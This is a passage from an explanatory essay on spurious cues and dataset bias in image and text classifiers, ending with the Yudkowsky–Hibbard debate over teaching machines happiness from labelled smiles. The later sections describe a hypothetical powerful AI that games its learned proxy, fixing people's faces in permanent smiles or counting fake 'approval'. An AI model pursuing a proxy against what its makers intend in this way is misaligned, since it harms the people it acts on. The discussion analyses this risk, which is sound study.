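For 400 of these pictures, the researchers also showed the models three control images: the same region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, a piece of background from the same photograph, and a patch of the region's average colour. If the face-like arrangement caused the models to answer "human", they should give that answer less often on all three controls. The table shows how often four of the models answered "human". LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM answer questions about pictures in words, while CLIP picks the category description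 that best matches the picture.

| Model | Object face | Shuffled | Background | Flat colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 25.0% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 59.0% | 51.5% | 100.0% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP (smaller version) | 18.8% | 86.0% | 28.2% | 31.0% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL gave similar answers on the object faces but differed on the controls. LLaVA-1.5's answer depended on the arrangement, whereas Qwen2-VL chose "human" for every blank patch, and even when it received no picture. These are small models, and more capable ones may behave differently, but any classifier needs the same check before anyone calls its false positives pareidolia.

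CLIP's result depended on how the categories were described. The researchers first described "other" as "none of the above", which gives CLIP little to match a picture against, and it assigned only 0.5 per cent of shuffled regions across the full collection to that category. They then used four phrases for each category, such as "household objects without a face" for "other". The share rose to 62 per cent, and CLIP now chose "human" more often for intact regions than for shuffled ones. A vague "other" category resembles a negative set with too little in it, because in both cases an input that isn't a face can be labelled as one when nothing else matches better.

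### Faces that a detector misses

Rowley's detectors trained on only 27 people missed many faces. WIDER FACE is far more varied, but it does not represent all people equally. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) labelled 16,256 WIDER FACE images by the perceived ethnicity and sex of the people in them. About 71 per cent of the labels were "White", while Asian, Black and Indian men and women each made up only 3.7 to 6.4 per cent, counting each combination of ethnicity and sex separately.

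The researchers first excluded images with extremely small, blurred or hidden faces, so that an uneven share of them across groups would not distort the comparison. They then trained YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on the remaining images and compared its recall for each group. Detection was still notably worse for Black faces. Next, they left out one group at a time from the training set and measured disparity, the standard deviation of recall across groups. Among ethnic groups, leaving out Black faces increased disparity the most.

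The second result shows that whether a group is in the training set affects how evenly the detector performs. But rarity alone doesn't explain the original gap, because Asian and Indian faces were also scarce. Differences in lighting or in the scenes photographed might contribute, but the experiment did not separate them. The labels also reflect one annotator's impressions. Even so, counting the training examples per group would have revealed that three groups were scarce, but not which of them the detector would miss most.

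## What a dataset must satisfy for the intended cue to be learned

Counting faces per group exposes only one kind of gap in a training set. Others depend on where the pictures come from, how somebody chose the negatives, and what the annotators took the labels to mean. Anyone who expects a detector to learn the intended cue from examples is relying on five assumptions about those examples:

1. Training and use share one process, including the proportion of faces. After a distribution shift, a cue that went with the label in training may no longer do so.
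2. The negatives represent the rest of the world. Where they don't, the detector can accept whatever is missing from them, such as drawn faces.
3. The positives and negatives come from the same sources, cameras and processing. If the faces are studio portraits and the non-faces are pieces of holiday snapshots, the studio lighting may separate the two categories as well as a face does.
4. Every combination of label and cue occurs. If all the faces are indoors and all the non-faces outdoors, the setting predicts the label without exception.
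5. The labels mark the intended property. Suppose the annotators label a window "face" whenever it shows a person's head. A detector trained on these labels will probably fire on the backs of heads, and a test with the same kind of labels will count those detections as correct.

A detector can still learn the intended cue from a dataset that violates several of these assumptions if the detector's inductive bias happens to favour that cue. In that case, the data alone do not rule out other cues.

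### A dataset of 1,000 windows

Take an invented training set in which most of the faces are indoors and most of the non-faces outdoors.

| | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 475 | 25 |
| Not a face | 25 | 475 |

The rule "indoors means face" labels 950 of these windows correctly, or 95 per cent, without using any part of a face. The 50 it mislabels are all the windows in the two small cells. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of label and cue where it does worst, is therefore zero.

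The rule's performance on another dataset depends on the proportions of faces and non-faces in each setting. If there are 250 windows for each combination of label and setting, the setting is independent of the label and the rule's accuracy falls to 50 per cent. In a set of indoor photographs where one window in 1,000 is a face, the rule labels every window a face, and only 0.1 per cent of its detections are correct. It would still score 95 per cent on held-out windows with the training set's proportions, but it would miss every outdoor face.

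The 50 windows in the small cells are counterexamples, training examples in which the spurious cue points to the wrong label. They are the only evidence in the dataset against the indoor rule, and they may not be enough. If many of the faces are so blurred that the best face-based rule available to the network gets 60 windows wrong, the indoor rule makes fewer errors, because it gets only 50 wrong. Labelling mistakes can have a similar effect. Suppose the annotators overlook the 25 outdoor faces, which are small and in shadow, and label them "not a face". A perfect face-based rule then does not match the labels on those 25 windows, and the indoor rule does not match the labels on the 25 indoor non-faces, so both score 97.5 per cent.

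Now set both small cells to zero, which leaves 475 indoor faces and 475 outdoor non-faces. Let $g$ be the indoor rule and $h$ a perfect face-based rule. For every remaining window $x_i$ with label $y_i$, both rules give the right answer, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{950}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)\neq y_i]=\sum_{i=1}^{950}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq y_i]=0,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. No count of errors can separate the two rules, either on these windows or on held-out ones from the same source.

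A wrong rule can still fit the dataset perfectly when only one cell is empty. If the 25 outdoor faces are put back, the indoor rule makes 25 mistakes. But a detector that fires on everything indoors and only on faces outdoors makes none, because the dataset still has no indoor non-faces.

### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

Nobody can draw up such a table for every cue in a real dataset, because most cues have no labels and many are ones nobody has thought of. Torralba and Efros took an indirect approach in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). They reasoned that if datasets were all fair samples of the same visual world, it should be very difficult to tell which one a picture came from.

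Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of 12 object and scene recognition datasets and trained a simple linear classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. On new images it was right 39 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data. Some of this accuracy reflects the datasets' different purposes, since some collect whole scenes and others single objects. So they repeated the test using only cars, cropped from the images in five datasets. The classifier named the right dataset 61 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, ImageNet tended to show racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

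Torralba and Efros tested whether these differences matter for recognising cars. They trained a separate classifier on 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without from each of six datasets, then tested every classifier on all six. The classifiers' mean average precision was 53.4 per cent on their own datasets and 27.5 per cent on the others. Both means weight the six test sets equally, so differences in difficulty between them can't explain the drop. A random ranking would score about 5 per cent, so the classifiers had still learned something that carries over to other datasets.

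The drop varied widely. The classifier trained on PASCAL VOC scored 7 per cent lower on other datasets than on its own, and the one trained on Caltech-101 scored 73 per cent lower. These figures depend on how hard each dataset's own test pictures are. When the task was to find people, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other datasets than on its own, mainly because Caltech-101 and MSRC were easy.

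Torralba and Efros suggest four causes. Selection bias is a preference for some kinds of picture, such as street scenes. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits; for example, nearly all the mugs in an online image search had the handle on the right. Label bias arises when annotators use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn". Negative set bias means that the negative examples don't represent the rest of the world. All four could have contributed to the fall from 53.4 to 27.5 per cent, and some of the fall may not come from spurious cues. A classifier trained only on side views may miss a car seen from the front even if it relies only on the car itself.

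### Exchanging the negative sets

Torralba and Efros wrote that negative set bias had received the least attention, so they tested it separately. They trained car and person detectors on each dataset's own positives and negatives, then tested each detector twice on positives from the same dataset. One test used negatives from that dataset, and the other used the same number of negatives from all six datasets combined. The table gives the average precision.

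| Dataset | Car, own negatives | Car, all negatives | Person, own negatives | Person, all negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 67.6% | 53.8% | 67.4% | 52.2% |
| LabelMe | 62.4% | 51.3% | 68.6% | 58.0% |
| PASCAL VOC | 56.3% | 47.1% | 53.8% | 42.6% |
| ImageNet | 60.5% | 65.2% | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Caltech-101 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |
| MSRC | 74.5% | 70.0% | 76.7% | 71.5% |

The detectors trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL VOC lost 15 to 22 per cent of their scores. Both tests used cars and people from the same dataset, so their viewpoint or labelling can't explain the loss. The detectors must have rated some negatives from other datasets as more like cars or people than the negatives they were trained to reject.

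The ImageNet detectors improved slightly. Torralba and Efros attribute this to the variety of ImageNet's negatives, though the other datasets' negatives may also have been easier than ImageNet's. They consider Caltech-101 and MSRC too easy to be affected. The combined set only approximates the rest of the world, so a detector that passes this test could still produce false positives on things that appear in none of the six datasets.

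Torralba and Efros also ask whether a negative set is large enough to direct a classifier to the right part of the picture. If every boat in a training set is on water, a classifier can identify the photographs of boats by responding to the water or a distant shore. They argue that the negatives must include many rivers, lakes and seas without boats, so that a classifier relying on water makes mistakes during training. They did not test this because it would require a huge number of labelled negatives.

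Their proposal fills the cell of the four-cell table for water without a boat. That rules out "water means boat", but the cell for boats on land is still empty. A classifier that requires both a boat and water would fit such a training set perfectly but miss a boat on a trailer. More negatives can't correct this, because the missing examples are positives.

Torralba and Efros used hand-designed image features, such as counts of edges in different directions. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015) tested whether features learned by a deep network would solve the problem, using the outputs of the late layers of a network already trained to classify objects. Across twelve datasets, a classifier using these learned features identified which dataset a picture came from more accurately than one using older features. Richer features evidently preserve more of what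 distinguishes one dataset from another.

The researchers also measured the effect of the negatives separately. A cow classifier trained on the MSRC collection reached an average precision of 97.7 per cent on its own dataset, but averaged only 21.3 per cent on three other datasets with their own cows and negatives. When the researchers kept those cows but took the negatives from MSRC, the average rose to 57.3 per cent, so nearly half of the loss came from unfamiliar negatives rather than unfamiliar cows. The same exchange made almost no difference to the classifier trained on PASCAL VOC (40.9 and 38.1 per cent). Each test used only 18 cows, so the individual figures are rough.

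### The same test on web-scale collections

Later datasets are far larger and were often collected automatically from across the web. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) reports that the test of guessing a picture's source is easier on such collections than it was in 2011. The study used YFCC, which holds 100 million pictures from the photo site Flickr, and two sets of captioned web images, CC and DataComp. After training on a million pictures from each, a network correctly identified the source of 84.7 per cent of new pictures, against 33.3 per cent by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4 per cent.

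As a control, Liu and He drew three sets of pictures at random from YFCC, so that all three came from the same process, and trained a network to tell them apart. With up to 10,000 pictures per set, the network could memorise which set each picture belonged to, but on new pictures it did no better than chance. The 84.7 per cent accuracy must therefore come from consistent differences between the collections.

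The nature of those differences matters to anyone who takes positives from one collection and negatives from another. Liu and He argue that the differences go beyond technical traces such as image compression. Accuracy stayed between 75 and 81 per cent when they blurred all the pictures, altered their colours or added noise in both training and testing. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) reduce the pictures to one kind of information at a time, such as colour, outlines or the objects shown, and measure how well the dataset can be identified from each.

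Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, propose a much less interesting cue, the original size of the picture. The three collections differ in typical image size, and resizing a picture to the size a network requires leaves faint traces that depend on its original size. The researchers trained three networks on the same task and then tested them on meaningless computer-generated textures. Of 1,000 textures that started at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. Of 1,000 that started at 640 by 640 pixels, a size common in CC, they assigned about half to CC.

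In another experiment, they subtracted each picture from a copy that they had shrunk and enlarged again, which leaves mostly the detail lost in resizing. Networks trained on these residues alone identified the right dataset 88 to 89 per cent of the time, slightly more often than networks trained on the original pictures.

Image size is clearly a usable cue, but it probably isn't the only one. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried to weaken the traces by shrinking every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarging it, and accuracy fell from about 85 to about 70 per cent. The remaining 70 per cent is hard to interpret, because some traces may have survived and the shrinking also removed real detail. They then grouped the pictures by content without using the dataset labels, and the three groups matched the three datasets for only 47 per cent of pictures. They conclude that the datasets differ little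 in content, but grouping by overall similarity can miss a real difference that a classifier trained to tell the datasets apart would use. The groups did reflect some differences in subject, with more people and interiors in CC, more product pictures in DataComp and more outdoor scenes in YFCC.

Both explanations lead to the same problem for someone building a face detector. If the faces came from CC and the non-faces from YFCC, the network could separate them partly by indoor and outdoor settings and partly by traces of resizing that no person would see. The network wouldn't need to be large. One of Liu and He's networks, with only about 7,000 adjustable weights, identified the correct dataset 72.4 per cent of the time.

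Text collections also have identifiable signatures. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that networks can identify which collection a passage came from with high accuracy, while people do poorly. The collections differ in formatting, vocabulary and subject matter, and these differences also appear in the text that language models produce after training on them.

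A classifier trained on several text datasets at once can retain associations specific to each. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to classify texts by emotion, by the writer's native language, or by their role in a medical abstract. They measured how closely the model's internal representation of each of several thousand keywords aligned with each category. These scores form a fingerprint of the classifier. To test whether a particular dataset had been used in training, they trained a reference classifier on that dataset alone and correlated the two fingerprints.

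On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the method scored 0.98 for the emotion datasets, 0.95 for the medical ones and 0.91 for the native-language ones. In the emotion group, a random half of a dataset was enough to produce a recognisable fingerprint, so the fingerprint seems to reflect how people collected and labelled the texts rather than which texts are included.

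The method requires access to the classifier's internals and can confuse closely related datasets. The medical result is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers made its datasets by splitting one collection into five topics. More importantly, the fingerprint includes every association between keywords and categories, including legitimate ones such as "tears" with sadness. The experiment shows that associations specific to a dataset can survive training on a mixture, but not that they cause mistakes.

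### When an added dataset lowers accuracy

Pooling several datasets might cancel out the peculiarities of each, but it can also make a classifier perform worse. In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (2012), Khosla, Zhou and colleagues trained linear car classifiers on four datasets. A classifier trained only on the dataset it was tested on reached an average precision of 74.3 per cent, averaged over the four, whereas a classifier trained on all four together reached 69.9 per cent and did worse on every dataset. The drop need not involve a spurious cue, because a simple linear rule may have to compromise between four different kinds of car picture.

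Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found a similar effect with a deep network and a spurious cue more likely to occur in practice. They used four public collections of chest X-rays from different hospitals and nine labels, most of them diseases. For each label, they trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on the same images plus those of a second hospital. They tested both networks on new images from both hospitals, divided into four groups by hospital and label, and recorded each network's worst-group accuracy.

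The second network had lower worst-group accuracy than the first in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43 per cent, even though only the second had been trained on images from both hospitals in the test. When the total number of training images was held fixed, the share rose to 51 per cent.

Their explanation is that pooling makes the hospital itself a cue. In the MIMIC collection, 6.82 per cent of 243,000 images are labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.31 per cent of 113,000 in the NIH collection. In the combined data, MIMIC contributes about 68 per cent of the images but 92 per cent of the pneumonia cases. Knowing the source therefore improves prediction in the pooled data, though it can't help within either hospital, where it is the same for every image. Both hospitals have images with and without the pneumonia label, so a dataset needs suitable proportions as well as every combination of label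 and cue.

The source is also easy to detect. A network given only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of an X-ray could tell images in MIMIC and CheXpert from those in the NIH collection and PadChest with 99.6 per cent accuracy. Networks trained only to predict disease also encoded the hospital in their internal representations. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from these representations almost perfectly, even for hospitals that had contributed no training images.

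A network can encode the hospital without using it to predict disease, so Compton and colleagues looked at which patients it got wrong. If hospital A has more disease than hospital B, the rule "patients from A are diseased and patients from B are healthy" is right about A's diseased patients and B's healthy ones, and wrong about the rest. A network that comes to rely on this rule should improve on the patients for whom the rule is right and get worse on the others. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases in which the added hospital lowered worst-group accuracy.

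That is good evidence for the hospital cue in most of these cases, though ten remain unexplained. Part of the harm may have a simpler cause, which is that adding a hospital with few cases makes the disease rarer in the training set, and a network trained on rarer cases tends to predict "diseased" less often for everyone. The harm was usually greater when the disease was less common in the added hospital than in the original one, but that is expected under either explanation. The classifiers were also poor to begin with. The median worst-group accuracy was 16 per cent for pneumonia and 36 per cent for an enlarged heart, so in many cases adding the second hospital made a bad classifier slightly worse.

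An added dataset can also help. When the task was to detect an enlarged heart, adding data from a second hospital almost always raised worst-group accuracy, even though the condition is much more common in some of the hospitals than in others. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to recognise in the image, so the hospital cue improves the network's predictions less. Balancing the disease rates across hospitals before pooling their data often helped too, but not always.

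Liu and He got a better result from pooling on a task without labels. They trained networks to recognise altered versions of the same picture, using the same total number of pictures from either one of six web-scale collections or an equal mixture of all six. The mixture gave the lowest average loss across the six, but on each collection, the network trained only on that collection did best. This task has no category labels that a picture's source could correlate with, so pooling can't create the kind of spurious cue that Compton and colleagues describe.

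## Why labelled examples leave the concept open

Each improvement to a dataset rules out particular wrong rules, as pictures of empty lakes rule out "water means boat". But if the learning method allows every possible rule, ruling out all but the intended one would take every possible picture.

### A proposal to teach machines happiness

In a 2001 paper, *Super-intelligent machines*, Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it.

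Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected that a superintelligent machine built this way might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard found this absurd. He replied that by the time anyone could build such a machine, it would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not mistake a smiley face for a human face.

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), responds with an argument that applies to any classifier trained on labelled examples. A picture of 65,536 pixels has no extra bit that marks it as a positive example, so a person labels it by applying a concept they have in mind. Many other concepts would have produced the same labels. Which one the machine learns depends on how it generalises, and nothing in the examples guarantees that it will be the one the person wants.

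He calls the mistake the fallacy of magical categories, which means expecting a simple word such as "happy" or "good", and some examples, to give a machine everything people mean by the word.

### Counting the concepts

In machine learning, a concept is a rule that accepts or rejects each possible input. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* counts the possible concepts in a textbook example about good days for tennis. Days vary in sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), temperature (warm or cold), humidity (normal or high) and wind (strong or weak), so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible days. A concept can accept or reject each of them, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible concepts.

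*Superexponential conceptspace*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the general form. Objects with $n$ yes-or-no properties have $2^n$ possible descriptions, and there are $2^{2^n}$ ways to sort those descriptions into two groups. For a black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels, $n$ is 65,536.

Labels reduce the number of candidates, but they say nothing about any input that has no label. Suppose a learner knows the correct labels of $m$ different inputs. The concepts that fit all of them number

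$$2^{2^n-m}.$$

For each remaining concept that accepts a new input, there is another that rejects it and agrees on every other input. Exactly half of the remaining concepts therefore accept the new input, whatever the labels were and however many there are. Even after labelling a million faces correctly, a learner that treated all concepts alike would have no reason to call the next one a face.

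Learning is possible only because learners don't consider most of these concepts. In the tennis example, a concept must, for each property, either require one value or allow any value, as "warm and humid" does. Including the concept that rejects every day, this leaves 109 concepts instead of 16.8 million. The essay gives three labelled days. Two are good, and both are sunny, warm and humid but have different winds. The third is bad, and it is rainy, cold, humid and windy. Only 6 of the 109 concepts fit these labels, compared with 2,097,152 of the unrestricted concepts.

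The advantage grows with the number of properties. With forty yes-or-no properties, about 64 well-chosen examples could single out one concept in the restricted language, while an unrestricted learner would need more than a trillion. But the restricted language can't express some ordinary concepts, such as "sunny or warm", so a learner using it will never find the true rule if it is one of these.

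A neural network is restricted in a similar way, though its designers rarely know exactly which concepts it favours. Rowley and colleagues' face detector examines windows of 400 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be $2^{2^{400}}$ possible concepts. The smaller of the networks they analysed has 2,905 connections. If each weight is stored in 32 bits, the network can express at most $2^{92{,}960}$ of those concepts, so its design excludes almost all of them before training begins. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias".

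### Three smiles and a few negatives

Yudkowsky invented two training sets for a machine that is supposed to learn what a smile is. The first, in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), an e-mail to Hibbard, has three smiles as positives and twelve negatives: six dogs, three cats, two boats and a car. The second, in his 2008 essay, also has three smiles but has eight negatives: four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car. The table shows whether each of four candidate concepts fits each set, assuming that the smiles and frowns are photographs of living people.

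| Candidate concept | Fits the 2006 set? | Fits the 2008 set? | Accepts a molecular smiley face? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human face | Yes | No, because it accepts the frowns | No |
| A smile, including a drawn one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An upturned curve | Yes, unless a negative contains one | Yes, unless a negative contains one | Yes |
| A smile on a living person | Yes | Yes | No |

In the 2006 set, every positive shows a human face and no negative does. A machine that learned "human face" from it would treat an angry crowd as evidence of happiness. The frowns in the 2008 set rule out that concept. The upturned curve might fail to separate positives from negatives in either set, because a boat's hull can form one when seen from the side. The lists give only names such as "Boat_1", so we can't tell whether any does.

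Neither set of labelled examples determines whether a molecular smiley face counts as a smile. The concepts "a smile, including a drawn one" and "a smile on a living person" give the same label to every training picture but different labels to the smiley. A million more photographs of smiling and frowning people would not distinguish between them. A single smiley labelled "no" would rule out the first, but somebody would have to think of including it, and the next undecided case might be a realistic miniature sculpture of a smiling face.

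Hibbard wanted people to be happy, so even "a smile on a living person" is the wrong target. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that has learned exactly the right category of facial expressions. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix people's faces in a permanent smile. The labels mark smiles rather than happiness, so the dataset violates the assumption that labels mark what the makers care about.

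For some cases, the right label doesn't exist when the examples are collected. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support was the subject of a long legal dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach anyone whether switching off her life support would be murder, because the people who labelled them would never have had to consider the question. This example supports a weaker conclusion about machines than the smiley does. Almost everyone would reject the smiley if asked, so there is an answer the machine could have learned. People disagreed about Schiavo, and a human student given only the Greek pictures would do no better than a classifier.

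### The tank story

Yudkowsky shows what can go wrong by retelling a story that has circulated among computer scientists for decades. The US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It classified the other half perfectly, but in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

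Since the photographs include no tanks in sunshine and no empty forests under cloud, "tank" and "cloudy" fit all of them equally well, including the held-out ones.

Yudkowsky says the story may not be true. The writer Gwern looked for its origin and concludes in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that it is not true as usually told. Versions in print since 1992 contradict each other on almost every detail. The tanks are in sunshine in some versions and under cloud in others, and they may be American, Soviet or made of plywood. The cue also varies between brightness, the angle of the shadows and how the film was developed. No version cites a report of the experiment. In some versions, the network fails on held-out photographs, which would point to memorising rather than a spurious cue.

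Gwern traces the story to a question at a conference. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He said he had suggested from the audience that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this.

The talk may have been about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who tried to recognise tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. If so, the suspicion was probably wrong. Their photographs seem to have been taken in similar light, and a 1962 project report describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which could explain why nobody published a rebuttal. The link between Fredkin's question and this project is a plausible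 conjecture by Gwern.

Gwern also argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger. Modern training usually evens out brightness, varies it at random, and starts from a network already trained on a million varied photographs. These steps make a pure brightness detector unlikely. They offer less protection against cues that nobody thought to remove, such as the hospital-specific traces in the chest X-rays that Compton and colleagues studied. The X-ray study is also better evidence than the tank story, because anyone can check how it was done.

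Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI research, told the tank story in 1992 and wrote that, instead of saying the network failed to generalise, one could say it had been using "a different definition of 'type'" all along. That conclusion would hold even if the story were false. Yudkowsky made the same point in a 2006 e-mail by reversing the story. In his version, the researchers want a weather detector, use the same photographs and labels with a slightly different learning algorithm, and find to their dismay that the network has learned to detect tanks.

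### Grue emeralds and simple rules

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised this problem for induction in general. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date $T$, or if it is blue and not examined before $T$. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules predict different colours for emeralds first examined after $T$.

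Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on the words one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to dismiss it as artificial. Let "bleen" apply to blue things examined before $T$ and to green things otherwise. A speaker who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before $T$, and bleen otherwise". Goodman's own solution was that people rely on "green" because they have long used it in successful predictions.

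A classifier's network design and training method act like this vocabulary, making some rules easier to learn than others. In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky recommends drawing simple boundaries around groups of similar things. That would exclude most of the $2^{2^n}$ concepts, because almost none of them has a description much shorter than a list of the inputs it accepts. It would also exclude "grue", at least for anyone who starts with "green" and "blue".

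But preferring simple concepts doesn't solve the smile problem. "A smile, including a drawn one" is an ordinary concept, and it is probably easier to express in terms of pixels than "a smile on a living person", which requires telling people from statues. Cloudy weather is also a simpler cue than a half-hidden tank. So the concepts most likely to cause trouble are a few simple ones, and the complicated ones matter much less than their huge number suggests.

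### Telling cases apart and classifying them

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, writes that even a simple neural network can learn to distinguish tiny smiley faces from human faces. He is surely right if the training set includes correctly labelled smiley faces, but neither of Yudkowsky's training sets includes any.

Hibbard also accuses Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligent machine could tell them apart. Two pictures are different if a single pixel differs, so a comparison is enough to tell them apart. Classifying them requires a decision about which differences matter, and the pictures don't contain that decision. For example, people can know that the Mona Lisa is paint on a panel and still say that she is smiling.

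The AI researcher Shane Legg made a more careful version of Hibbard's objection in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He agreed that rewarding a machine for happy faces was a bad idea, because the goal is too shallow to capture what people intend. But he held that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. In his view, a superintelligent machine might fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it had confused smiling faces with happy people.

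Yudkowsky answered that a case can fall under several deep abstractions at once. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an item for sale, and a better understanding of apples doesn't reveal which of these a label refers to. He added that Legg's point works against Hibbard's proposal, because a machine that never confuses smiles with happiness will go on pursuing smiles if its makers reward it for them.

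This answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't show that a capable learner would probably choose the wrong concept. Yudkowsky claims in his e-mail that a neural network "the size of a planet" would have failed on the tank photographs in the same way, but his argument gives no reason to believe this. The outcome depends on how the network generalises, which is affected by its size and design. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment with stars and moons, one kind of network learned location, which another kind could not have learned from the same pictures.

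Hibbard's best reply is in his e-mail of 15 June 2006, also headed *Re: Two draft papers*. He argues that people agree about most classifications, which is how they understand each other, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if its training rewarded it for agreeing with them. He also withdrew the hard-wired recogniser he had proposed in 2001, and wanted the machine to keep learning what people and their emotions are.

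That is an improvement, because a machine that keeps learning can obtain labels for cases missing from its first examples. Some training methods similarly keep several concepts open until a person has judged the inputs those concepts classify differently. For the smiley face, one such judgement would be enough, as long as the machine gets it before acting.

But the machine also has to learn what counts as agreement. Yudkowsky objects that it might count tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" just as it would count people saying so. This is the smiley problem with approval in place of smiles. Whether it is equally serious depends on how the machine learns to recognise approval, and neither writer describes a learning method in enough detail to settle that.

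### What the count leaves out

Later critics object that counting the concepts that fit the examples doesn't help much in predicting what a trained network will do, because inductive bias makes some of those concepts more likely to be learned than others. The face detectors show that the critics are right. If training picked at random from all the possible concepts that fit the examples, the result would accept about half of all new windows, but one of Rowley's networks wrongly accepted about one in 90,000.

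Yudkowsky would agree with the premise, since he concludes that bias almost entirely determines which concept a classifier learns from its examples. The dispute is about which concepts the bias favours. His examples suggest that it will often favour one the classifier's makers didn't intend, while his critics consider him too pessimistic about neural networks. We can settle this only by measuring what networks actually learn, not by the count.

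The critics also dispute the idea that training again on the same data could produce an entirely different concept. The early face detectors again give them some support. Rowley's two networks shared far more false detections than chance would predict, so the rules they learned must have had a good deal in common. But these shared mistakes also show that a consistent bias need not be a bias towards the intended concept. Consistency does make a wrong concept easier to study, because what researchers learn about one network is more likely to hold for the next.

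One example in *Magical Categories* is out of date. Yudkowsky compares Hibbard's plan to training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves and expecting it to produce winning ones. He writes that people in the 1950s believed AI might be that simple, and that it turned out not to be. Networks have since learned to play chess from records of games, and the leading chess program Stockfish now uses a neural network to evaluate positions.

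The comparison is partly right, because Stockfish also searches through possible moves, and AlphaZero, another very strong program, learned by playing against itself rather than from a fixed set of examples. Chess is also an easy case in one respect, because its rules define exactly what a win is. The label "won" therefore means the same thing even in an unfamiliar position.

### Learned faces and language models

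AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* uses faces as evidence that machines can learn complicated concepts accurately. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile because leaving out a single component, such as a dislike of boredom, could ruin the outcome. AI Impacts replies that one could call faces fragile for the same reason, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But networks trained on photographs don't leave out the nose. The article shows eight computer-generated portraits from a website, which were not cherry-picked, and all of them look like ordinary people. It suggests that such omissions come from working from memory, as when a child draws a face without a nose or a person writes down human values and forgets boredom.

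This is good evidence against one version of the worry, that a learner will omit an important part of a concept because nobody wrote it down. Many photographs of faces contain a nose, so a learner can pick that up from the data without anyone mentioning it. The same evidence is weaker for the molecular smiley face, because the data don't settle whether it counts as a face. A network can draw excellent faces without having learned whether a sculpture should count as one.

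Critics of the essay have asked a language model whether the smiley faces it describes would be a good outcome, and got the correct answer, no. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that no training data can fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". That may still be true if "fully" means every possible case, but language models have learned far more of the boundary than his three smiles and eight negatives would suggest.

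The comparison is not quite fair to the essay, because a language model learns from a huge amount of text about what people want, probably including discussions of this example. A test on borderline cases that nobody has written about would be more informative. The result still shows that a concept that a few pictures leave open can be learned from a richer source.

### The "faciest" image

We can use a classifier to label inputs that arise independently of it, or to search for the input it scores highest. A camera that detects faces in holiday photographs does the first. The machine in Hibbard's 2001 proposal would do the second, because it would choose its actions by how much recognised happiness they produce. Molecular smiley faces are a danger only in the second case, because they would not turn up in holiday photographs.

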